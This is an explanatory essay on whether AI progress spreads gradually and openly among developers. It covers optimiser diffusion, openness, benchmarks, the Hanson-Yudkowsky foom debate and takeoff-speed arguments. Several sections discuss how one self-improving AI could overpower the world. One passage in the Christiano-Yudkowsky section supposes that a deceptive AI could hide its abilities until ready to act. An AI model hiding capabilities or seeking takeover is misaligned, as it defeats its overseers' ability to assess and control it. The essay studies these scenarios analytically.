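# How AI progress is shared among organisations, and whether it stays gradual and open

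## The question and the terms it needs

AI progress spreads when an advance in one organisation becomes available to others. The most capable AI systems come from a few developers, meaning organisations that train their own large AI models, but the ideas in those systems have come from many firms, laboratories and universities. Whether progress will stay gradual and open is uncertain, because leading firms now publish less, keep some of their best models to themselves and use AI for part of their AI research.

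Muon is a recent advance in training that anyone could follow from the start. It is an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers it learns) after each batch of training data. AdamW was the default optimiser for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Its updates can change a layer of the model a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. Muon averages recent adjustments to the layer and evens out the result, so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. In the tests in *Muon* (2025), Muon needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's computation to reach any given level of error. The paper compares its results with earlier ones on models of up to 4 billion parameters, so the saving on the very largest models is less certain.

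Keller Jordan and six colleagues published Muon, with working code, on a blog rather than in a journal on 8 December 2024. Specialist papers such as *Muon-LoGo* (2026) and *EnergyCal* (2026) still cite the blog post. Rivals could read the idea that day, but someone had to make the method work at scale before it could give them a better model. A team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in early 2025. *MuonAll* (2025) describes their two changes. They added AdamW's "weight decay", which shrinks the parameters a little at each step, and tuned the size of the updates. They tested the result by training a model on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments), and released the model too. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2 followed in July 2025, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that can spoil training.

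Then a competitor, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, adopted Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan's group and Moonshot's, and explains that DeepSeek trains most of the model with Muon. The company kept AdamW for a few components and left out one of Moonshot's stabilising techniques because its own design already prevented the problem. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after the blog post. That period includes testing, adaptation, the choice of when to start a new model and the training itself, so it is a poor measure of how long the company took to learn of Muon, which was public all along. If Jordan's group had kept the method secret, a rival would also have had to wait for a leak, hire someone who knew it or discover it independently.

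### What goes into a model

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) name three main inputs to AI capability in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND. Compute is the computing power a developer uses to train, test and run models. Data is the material the models learn from. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how, like Muon, that make a system better or cheaper for the same compute and data. They also point out that a stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without engineers to carry it out, so skilled people belong on the list as well.

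Insights are the easiest of these to copy. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea as compact as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A whole training pipeline is harder to take because it may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Data is easy to copy once somebody has access to it, but developers seldom give access. Researchers who change jobs bring know-how that no document records, but each can work for only one employer at a time. Nobody can copy compute, so every follower has to buy or rent its own chips, at a price most organisations now can't afford.

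Better algorithms make up for some missing compute. RAND reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, they halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower who arrives a year late with up-to-date methods needs roughly a third of the compute the leader used. This rate is an average over many models, and the follower only matches the leader's performance from a year earlier.

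A finished model can also be copied, because it consists of a file of weights, the parameters learned in training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who obtains the weights can run the model at once without doing any research, while someone who obtains an insight still has to train a model but can use the insight in every later model too. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who had learned this technique before its publication would not have obtained a model, but could have used the technique to improve every model they trained afterwards.

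### Kinds of openness

People use the word "open" for several different things, and a developer can grant one of them while refusing the others.

A published paper shares an idea, but readers may still have to implement it themselves. DeepSeek's V4 report, for example, describes its version of the Muon optimiser step by step, and the reader has to write the code. Released code saves most of that work. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) includes code for a small improvement to Muon. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step in proportion to the learning rate, which sets how large the training steps are. The new version also multiplies this shrinkage by the current learning rate divided by its peak, so the decay fades faster as training winds down. The paper notes that the same idea can be applied to several other optimisers by changing a few lines of code.

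Released data is much rarer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable "open" releases includes the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. One exception outside that group is a Swiss public consortium, which trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

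Most companies use "open model" to mean an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, though the data and training code may stay secret. The leading example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers all 2.8 trillion parameters under the company's own licence. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, they take up 5.6 terabytes, far too much for a home computer. An organisation with enough servers can run the model, modify it and keep it whatever Moonshot later decides.

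A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and outsiders can at most pay to send it requests. Anthropic sells access to Claude Opus 5.5 this way. A model can go from paid access to open weights within days. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was available only as a service when it came out on 23 October 2026, at half the price of Opus 5.5. Its weights followed on 4 November.

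A withheld model is one that its developer uses internally or gives only to selected partners. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. Withheld models make it harder to measure the frontier, which is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached at a given date. Public tests can measure only the frontier of released models. The internal frontier may be further ahead, and outsiders cannot directly tell how far.

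### Three claims that can come apart

"Shared" AI progress may mean that progress is gradual, that it is open, or that the resulting capability is widely held. Progress is gradual if it comes from many small advances. Lumpiness is the degree to which it comes from a few large ones instead. Progress is open if the knowledge and the models reach outsiders. Capability is widely held if many independent organisations can build systems near the frontier, or at least run them without the owner's permission. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

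The record of the past few years shows progress that is fairly gradual and yet concentrated at the top. Seeing this takes a common yardstick, because no single test suits both the weak models of 2023 and the strong ones of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and fits all these numbers together so that they match the observed scores as closely as possible through the formula

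expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. If the benchmark's slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises that percentage a lot. Epoch AI fixes the capability scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so only differences between values on the scale are meaningful.

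On this scale, the best released models have improved at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. Epoch AI lists 23 models that set a record in one period or the other, and all 23 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The change of pace in 2024 makes it harder to call progress gradual, because it coincided with the arrival of one new kind of system, the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

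The index has weaknesses that matter for judging who leads whom. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped write, although the index belongs to Epoch AI alone. Small differences between models' scores are unreliable. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159 to 166, and several rivals fall inside that range. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two top models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and neither met the standard the group expects of an employee.

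Progress can also be sudden but shared. If somebody published a very large improvement the same day they found it, every developer with enough compute could make the same jump in capability. The nearest historical case is the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017 and competitors built on freely. It is an imperfect example because the gains took years of larger and larger training runs to appear, but it shows that a big idea need not stay with its discoverers. Muon, by contrast, is a modest saving that several groups improved in turn and in public, so it was both gradual and shared.

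Openness is also distinct from wide possession. If a public paper gives a complete recipe but only five companies can afford to follow it, capability stays concentrated. Conversely, several firms may keep their work secret and still reach the same level because each makes the same discovery independently. Paid access is harder to classify, because it lets millions of people use a capability that one company holds and can withdraw.

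### The main developers in December 2026

The leading developers are three US companies, Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (the Gemini 4 models). Which is ahead depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 the top score, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first. Meta, xAI and Amazon also train large models, and Amazon's Ergo is the strongest US model with open weights. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Most of them release weights, and the best of these open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the leading US models by Raschka's measure. Public groups include the Swiss consortium and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Universities have often taken part as partners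 of firms, as Tsinghua University did with Z.ai on GLM-4.6.

### Why the answer matters

Openness has both risks and benefits for safety. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. A report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. Secrecy is also risky, because outsiders cannot look for dangers in a model they cannot test.

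A leak can wipe out a lead that took years and billions of dollars to build, which gives firms good reason to publish less. Their customers benefit when advances spread, because a close competitor gives them an alternative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society does better when general improvements spread or when their owners control them.

The effect of AI on political power depends mostly on whether capability is widely held. A company or government far ahead of everyone else would have abilities that nobody else could match and perhaps nobody could restrain. If followers stay a few months behind, that danger is smaller, but laws aimed only at the leaders are also less effective. Rules for three American companies, for example, would cover today's frontier but miss developers who reach the same level a few months later.

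## The dispute over whether one project could get far ahead of the rest

Followers are months behind the leaders today, but some people expect a future leader to get far ahead of everyone else within weeks. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had the best-known argument about this in late 2008, on a blog they had shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) contains their posts, along with a live debate from 2011 and a technical report Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

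Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would change the world more than almost anything before it. Hanson guessed that the economy would then double every week to month, instead of about every sixteen years. The two men disagreed about where the growth would happen. Hanson expected a whole economy of firms and machines to grow together, while Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself, within weeks or even hours, until it was far more capable than anything else on Earth. Both men called this rapid self-improvement "foom". Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

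### Hanson's case: many small tools, widely traded

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable, then described the nearest real case. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart explained how people could use computers to build better computer tools. His team did this, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

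Engelbart understood the key ideas years before others did but still failed, so Hanson concluded that a few key ideas are not enough. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to improve the team's ability to make the next tools, so the feedback loop was too weak to take off.

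Hanson later put his position in terms of content and architecture. Content is the many small, separable parts of a system, while architecture is the basic design that everything else depends on. If AI systems improve mostly by adding content, and developers follow common standards so that they can share it, the AI industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the others.

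In a 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", Hanson compared minds to cities. He cited an estimate that the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mostly because of who and what is already there. Anyone who could design an equally attractive city from scratch would make a fortune, but nobody can, because a city works well through many details that no one understands as a whole. New technology improves all cities a little at a time, and Hanson expected minds to improve in the same way. The comparison explains his view better than it supports it, since Yudkowsky claimed that minds, unlike cities, have a compact theory that can be discovered.

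His list of what separates winners from losers is more useful as evidence because people can check it. The best firm's advantage grows when competitors start with unequal resources, when each win makes the next one easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when firms need inputs from each other, share standards or can find out what their rivals are doing. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several more, including how much competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work.

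Hanson also applied the list to history. One early form of life seems to have wiped out every other, but the latecomers to farming and industry still made large gains. He thought the difference was mainly that information had come to leak more easily. By the same reasoning, the gap between AI developers should widen if the leaders stop the leaks.

### Yudkowsky's case: deep insights and gains that stay put

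Yudkowsky believed that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. His evidence came from evolution. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and much the same parts, yet only humans do science. Natural selection also took far less time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky inferred that better brain designs do not become steadily harder to find, at least up to the human level.

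Hanson replied that humans had pulled ahead through culture. Language let them keep and pass on what they learned, and culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. A small biological difference could then have produced an enormous gap without any great advance in brain design. Both accounts fit the one case available, so the comparison with chimpanzees does little to show which is right.

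Yudkowsky's next premise was that an AI able to redesign itself would grow in a new way. He illustrated this with a bond. If the owner spends the interest each year, total earnings *y* rise in a straight line over time *t*, at a rate *m*:

*y* = *mt*.

If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, earnings grow in proportion to what has already built up:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives *y* = e^(*mt*).

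On this view, human researchers are like the first owner because they produce better science but cannot use it to rebuild their own brains. An AI that finds a better way to store memories can install it and continue its research with better memory.

Although Yudkowsky did not think such equations could predict a real AI's progress, he used them to argue that the outcome would be extreme, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 further neutrons on average, about a quarter of one per cent of the original number remains after 10,000 rounds; if it releases 1.0006, the number grows about 400-fold. Yudkowsky expected most self-improving programs to fizzle out, like Eurisko, a 1980s program that rewrote some of its own rules and then stalled. But once an AI passed the threshold, he thought, only an unlikely balance of forces would keep its progress at a pace people could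 follow.

Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that economies are full of loops in which two things speed each other up, but dozens of other factors usually dampen them and keep growth roughly exponential. He also asked how many insights a takeover would require. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's power would make it about a million times stronger, but Hanson thought a small AI would need to grow by about twenty orders of magnitude (a one followed by twenty zeros) to overpower the world. Yudkowsky answered that people would first spend years bringing the AI to a critical point. From there it would need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to reach molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), which would provide the rest of the growth. A million is six orders of magnitude, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for this stage if Yudkowsky was right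 about nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky needed a further argument to show that only one AI would benefit, and he relied on the difficulty of sharing. If two AIs saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of an apple and build further knowledge on it, in an internal code the other could not interpret. It would usually be easier to give a new AI the raw data and let it learn for itself. Changes to an AI's program would be just as hard to transfer between different designs, so Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay where they arose. He accepted that developers could sell a very general method, but he saw few methods in wide use.

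Hanson thought this was typical of a young field and would not last. Inventors try many incompatible versions of a new technology, such as steam-powered cars, before most settle on one. Companies with customers also put more effort into compatibility than academics do.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this and Hanson's argument together persuaded him that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He still expected a local takeoff, mainly because he expected self-improvement to bring such large gains. In his most extreme example, a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it. No rival would find it in the same five seconds, however freely everyone had shared their work before.

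| | One project leaps ahead | Everyone advances together |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI systems | Too varied for projects to trade knowledge | Similar enough to trade knowledge and improvements |
| Research results | Leading projects keep most of them secret | Developers sell or publish nearly all of them |
| Number of projects | Few leaders | Very many |
| Source of an AI's improvement | Mostly its own changes to itself | Mostly other AIs and published research |
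| A small lead | Grows until nobody can catch up | Stays small, because copying is cheaper than inventing |

Yudkowsky noted that these conditions need not go together, and in 2026 they do not. Designs are similar and followers catch up within months, as in the right-hand column, but there are few leaders and they publish less than they used to, as in the left-hand column.

### Separate services or one general system

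Even if no developer gets far ahead, a single AI might end up doing most of the world's work. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, argued against this in his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Hanson reviewed in 2019 in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many services, often from separate firms, each with a limited job such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design or testing a system. To cure cancer, people would use AI to help split the problem into narrower tasks, and would check that each task was safe. A separate service would train the systems that did these jobs, so AI could speed up AI research without any single AI needing to improve itself.

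Hanson pointed out that this claim is about the lumpiness of tasks, whereas his earlier argument was about the lumpiness of innovation. He supported it with the economics of firm size. A firm must decide whether to make or buy each thing it needs. It does better to make things that must fit closely with its central decisions or that it cannot easily specify in a contract with a supplier. A carmaker, for instance, might design its own engines but buy its tyres. When neither reason applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

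Marx and Engels expected every industry to become a monopoly and the monopolies to merge. According to Hanson's review, most scholars now doubt that firms would grow so large even without regulation. Hanson saw the fear of one all-powerful AI as a similar mistake. He suggested that anyone worried about giant AI firms should start with the policies that favour size, such as regulations with fixed compliance costs and taxes on trade between firms but not on work within them.

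The critics Hanson quoted thought that unified systems would work better. Peter McCluskey estimated that checking every subtask might delay a cancer cure by hours or perhaps months, and worried that such delays could tempt people to hand the whole job to one agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed to deep learning, the method behind today's large models. In image recognition and language, systems that learned a whole task from start to finish had beaten systems that people had assembled from parts. He expected separate services to come first, because they need less compute, and a single general agent to overtake them later at most tasks. Another critic added that if many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to combine them. Hanson replied that even the best learned systems contain a lot of structure, and that larger ones would need more.

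So far Drexler's critics have been right about how many kinds of work a single system can do. One language model can now translate a letter, write a program and explain a blood test. Yudkowsky expected this in 2008, when he said that an AI with human skill in only one profession would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. But several competing firms sell these general models, so their breadth has not led to a market with one supplier, and that part of Drexler's picture holds for now.

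### How the premises have held up

A 2023 retrospective posted on a web forum assessed the predictions in the collected debate that later events had tested. It gave Yudkowsky two fairly clear wins and Hanson three, and left a couple of larger questions open. Readers disputed several of the scores.

Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on two points. The first was timing. Hanson had thought it somewhat more likely that engineers would first copy a human brain into a computer, which is still far off. The second was Cyc, a huge database of facts and rules that people have been entering by hand since the 1980s. Hanson liked the project's emphasis on content. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little to begin with. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English word in the database with a meaningless symbol to see what the program could still do. He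 thought it could do almost nothing apart from a little logic and arithmetic. Systems that learn from data have since far outperformed Cyc. Hanson himself conceded in 2011 that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

Hanson's broader point, that an AI must inherit a great deal of human knowledge, has held up better, since language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. But they do so through a general learning method, as Yudkowsky preferred. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture, and today's models are much closer to that approach than to Cyc. Yudkowsky has since pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that a program for one game is weak evidence about general intelligence.

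Hanson was right about shared designs. The variety of designs that Yudkowsky saw at conferences in 2008 has mostly gone, and nearly all language models now use the transformer. An improvement made for one model therefore tends to help the others. For example, Moonshot adopted Muon from a blog post, and DeepSeek then adopted it too.

It is harder to judge whether trained models can share what they have learned. The retrospective also sided with Hanson on this, because developers often reuse parts of trained networks. For example, they can attach an image-processing network to a language model. They can also average the weights of two models that began as copies of the same one, which often combines the skills of both. Several readers replied that averaging works only for networks that share a starting point and their early training, which rules out models from rival companies. A model can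 be trained on a rival model's outputs, but the rival's knowledge cannot simply be copied into it. Another reader sided with Yudkowsky, since developers mostly train each new model from scratch.

That reader has a good case, because starting again from the raw data is what Yudkowsky predicted. But he was wrong to conclude that the gains would therefore stay with the project that made them. Engineers read each other's papers and code, and can use the same method in two models whose weights have nothing in common.

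The dispute over compute matters most for who can take part. Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more compute. Later events favoured Hanson's view, as developers doubled the compute they used in training runs about every six months from 2012 to 2020.

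One reader objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. Algorithms have certainly mattered. Epoch AI estimated that they halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. If that is right and the two rates are comparable, algorithms contributed a little under half of the combined gain. In a later discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky blamed the heavy use of compute on researchers' limitations and did not accept that AI inherently needs so much. He has also called for international limits on large clusters of AI chips.

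A project that needs a vast data centre cannot grow unnoticed in a basement, as the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario might have done, so a secret leap is less likely. But needing a data centre also gives the richest firms an advantage that sharing ideas does not remove, because their rivals cannot copy the data centre.

The retrospective judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, but allowed for anything from a tie to a large win. One reader thought Yudkowsky came off better on a fresh reading, because his arguments could still hold despite their main error, a low opinion of simple networks trained at great scale. Another doubted that Hanson deserved credit for the rise of deep learning, since his admiration for Cyc suggested that deep learning should have failed. Both men wrote so loosely that readers could still argue about what they had predicted, which is a good reason not to rely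 on the overall verdict. The individual items are more informative, and Hanson came out ahead on shared designs and shared improvements, the ones that bear most directly on whether advances spread.

Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would count against his view. In one, programmers with only partial understanding build a mind that does many things well but cannot redesign itself. It already runs on huge amounts of hardware, and its makers improve it smoothly to the level of an average person. He thought this unlikely but possible, and it describes the past several years fairly well. He ruled out a further outcome, in which people improve such a mind past the level of a very clever human and it still progresses smoothly, without ever taking over its own design. Current models beat experts at some tasks and fall short of an ordinary employee at others, so this prediction is only now starting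 to be tested, as AI takes on more of AI research.

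## Whether AI advances in small steps or large ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether AI improves in small steps or large ones. Step size matters to developers because it largely determines how much of a lead a secret gives them. If a year's progress comes from 100 equal advances, each accounts for 0.12 months of progress, so a developer that knows everything its rivals know and keeps ten advances secret is 1.2 months ahead. If a single advance instead accounts for half of the year's progress, a developer that keeps only that one secret is six months ahead.

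An organisation with a secret advance keeps its lead until a rival learns of the advance or finds it independently, but rivals have secrets too. If two competitors each hold ten small secrets, their leads roughly cancel out. One very large secret is harder to offset, because the other side would need a discovery of similar size. When progress comes in large steps, leads therefore last longer and who gets them depends more on luck.

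### Hanson's citation test

In 2018 Hanson argued that anyone who expects one AI project to jump far ahead must think AI progress comes in unusually large steps. Research on innovation generally finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. To check whether AI is an exception, he proposed looking at citations, since bigger advances tend to attract more of them. If machine learning depends on a few huge advances, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers than those of other fields.

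Earlier research found that citations follow the same distribution in most disciplines once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. Many papers receive few citations, and a few receive very many. Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to look much the same. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, he repeated that the pattern does not depend on the field and added that the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. AI Impacts is a research group that studies, among other things, what the history of technology implies for AI.

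Hanson noticed a possible flaw within days of proposing the test. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. The best paper of the year would then attract the same share of citations whether it made models 2 per cent better or twice as good, and every field would produce the same curve however lumpy its progress. Hanson thought this unlikely, but the worry is serious because it would be odd if every discipline advanced in steps of the same relative size. The shared curve may therefore reflect how academics cite more than how knowledge grows. Hanson suggested the value of patents as a more direct measure.

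### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The two men argued over a concrete case, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, pointed out that it needed only four of Google's specialised chips and three days of playing against itself to surpass human players. It was also simpler than its predecessors, using one neural network instead of two to suggest moves and judge positions.

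Yudkowsky thought this counted against Hanson. The program played better because it didn't use the centuries of human knowledge about Go. DeepMind, the laboratory that built it, had pulled far ahead without buying specialised parts from other firms. And in about two years Go programs had gone from being no threat to professionals to being far better than them, without any program redesigning itself.

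Hanson replied that one very large earthquake should not much change estimates of how often large earthquakes happen, and that the same holds for research gains. He said two large steps in a row would be stronger evidence. In the 2019 interview he accepted that AlphaGo was a large step, but thought it no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing.

Hanson's statistical point is sound, though it leaves open how much a lump is worth to the laboratory that finds one. Yudkowsky suggested that others could not simply build AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise in making existing ideas work, or both. Neither is a secret idea, so AlphaGo Zero may be better evidence for the importance of compute and know-how than for that of single great insights.

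One of Hanson's readers objected that small steps can add up to a sudden result. The first atomic bomb depended on many separate improvements, none of which alone raised the maximum yield of a nuclear device above zero. Together they raised it to the equivalent of 22,000 tonnes of TNT. A count of citations or patents could look ordinary until the day of the test.

If AI works like this, a short lead could produce a very large gap in capability. A team one month behind would have nothing comparable to the winner's system for that month. But the winner's advantage would come from finishing first, and a rival that already knew most of the steps would not stay behind for long.

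### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for jumps of this kind in other technologies. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above the earlier trend, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology had been gaining two points a year and scored 600 five years ago, but now scores 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-point gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

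The group examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Twelve of them, or 32 per cent, contained at least one jump of at least a century's progress that clearly broke with the past. Ten events caused all of these jumps. But the researchers had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32 per cent as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. Even in these trends, such jumps accounted for only 14 per cent of total progress on average.

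Some of the jumps had steady progress behind them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner a few years later, but early planes could fly only a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years planes gained speed and range, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one had the range to fly the whole way. That plane crossed in 1919, about four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so the record jumped.

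Nuclear weapons were different, since physicists had found a new source of energy. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as strong as TNT by weight to twice as strong. One of the first atomic bombs was about 4,500 times as strong, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace also mentions the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, as a possible reason for the jump. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the bombs were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

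The two AI trends in the collection contained no jump of ten years or more. One was the playing strength of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition, including the 2012 result of AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Only two years of earlier contest results were available for comparison with AlexNet.

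The group then asked whether AI was likely to be an exception. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers arguments for a jump in progress around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. One argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever finds it would make most of the remaining progress at once. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps.

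Another argument is that a small technical gain could make a system enormously more valuable by taking it past a threshold. AI Impacts replied with an imaginary gun that is worth a hundred times more once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the jump in speed would make the gun much more expensive, without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts did not know how well evidence supported this reasoning. It found none of the arguments for a large AI discontinuity convincing, but still considered the question open.

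This evidence makes a sudden leap equal to a century of progress, or even a decade, look unlikely. It is much less informative about the smaller leads that developers now care about. AI Impacts mentions a 2007 jump in chess programs worth a little over five years of earlier progress, which is too small to meet its ten-year threshold. Language-model developers are months apart, so a five-year jump would give one of them an enormous lead.

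### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the dispute, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Christiano thus expected annual growth to rise from 3 per cent to about 19 per cent before reaching 100 per cent. Even his "slow" takeoff would transform the world quickly, and he gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

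Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. That system would already be extremely useful, so people would use it and the economy would speed up. The more capable system would arrive in a world that earlier systems had already changed. If he is right, a modest technical lead brings only a modest advantage, since the developer in second place has something nearly as good.

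Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees poses a difficulty for the view that AI advances in small steps. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release large abilities in those areas. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, and he did not expect them to miss such an easy gain for long.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage. He accepted that powerful systems have predecessors but denied that the predecessors must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, the same pile of uranium and graphite could almost do so. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were not slightly slower planes. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky also asked where he could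 find a cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky argued that the chimpanzee example showed that small changes can have very wide effects, and that this mattered more than what evolution was selecting for. AI researchers might also come across such a change. He also doubted Christiano's economic test, because regulators could keep useful systems such as self-driving cars out of the economy for years, and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to act. He expected world output to grow at an ordinary pace until AI brought it to a sudden end.

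The disagreement depends on whether a system with 95 per cent of the technology has close to 95 per cent of the effect. Christiano's argument works best for abilities that companies already measure and sell, because they have a strong incentive to make small improvements as soon as they can. It works less well for an ability that is useless until it is complete, as transatlantic flight was. Historical comparisons can't settle the matter and are less useful than measurements of AI itself, because Christiano and Yudkowsky could each find inventions that supported his view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis".

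### What algorithmic progress has consisted of

Early studies suggested that algorithms improve in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 survey in which Grace looked at chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over years, though she warned that her examples probably favoured fast-moving problems.

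The estimate that better algorithms halve the compute language models need about every eight months comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all of which researchers had tested on how well they predicted the words of standard texts. They then fitted an equation of this form:

prediction error = (*A* / *N*^α) e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B* / *D*^β) e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

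Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and *Y* is the year, counted from a reference year *Y*₀. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. The first part of each term describes how error falls as models and datasets grow. The exponential part describes how algorithms improve over time, so that a model of a given size performs like a larger one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months.

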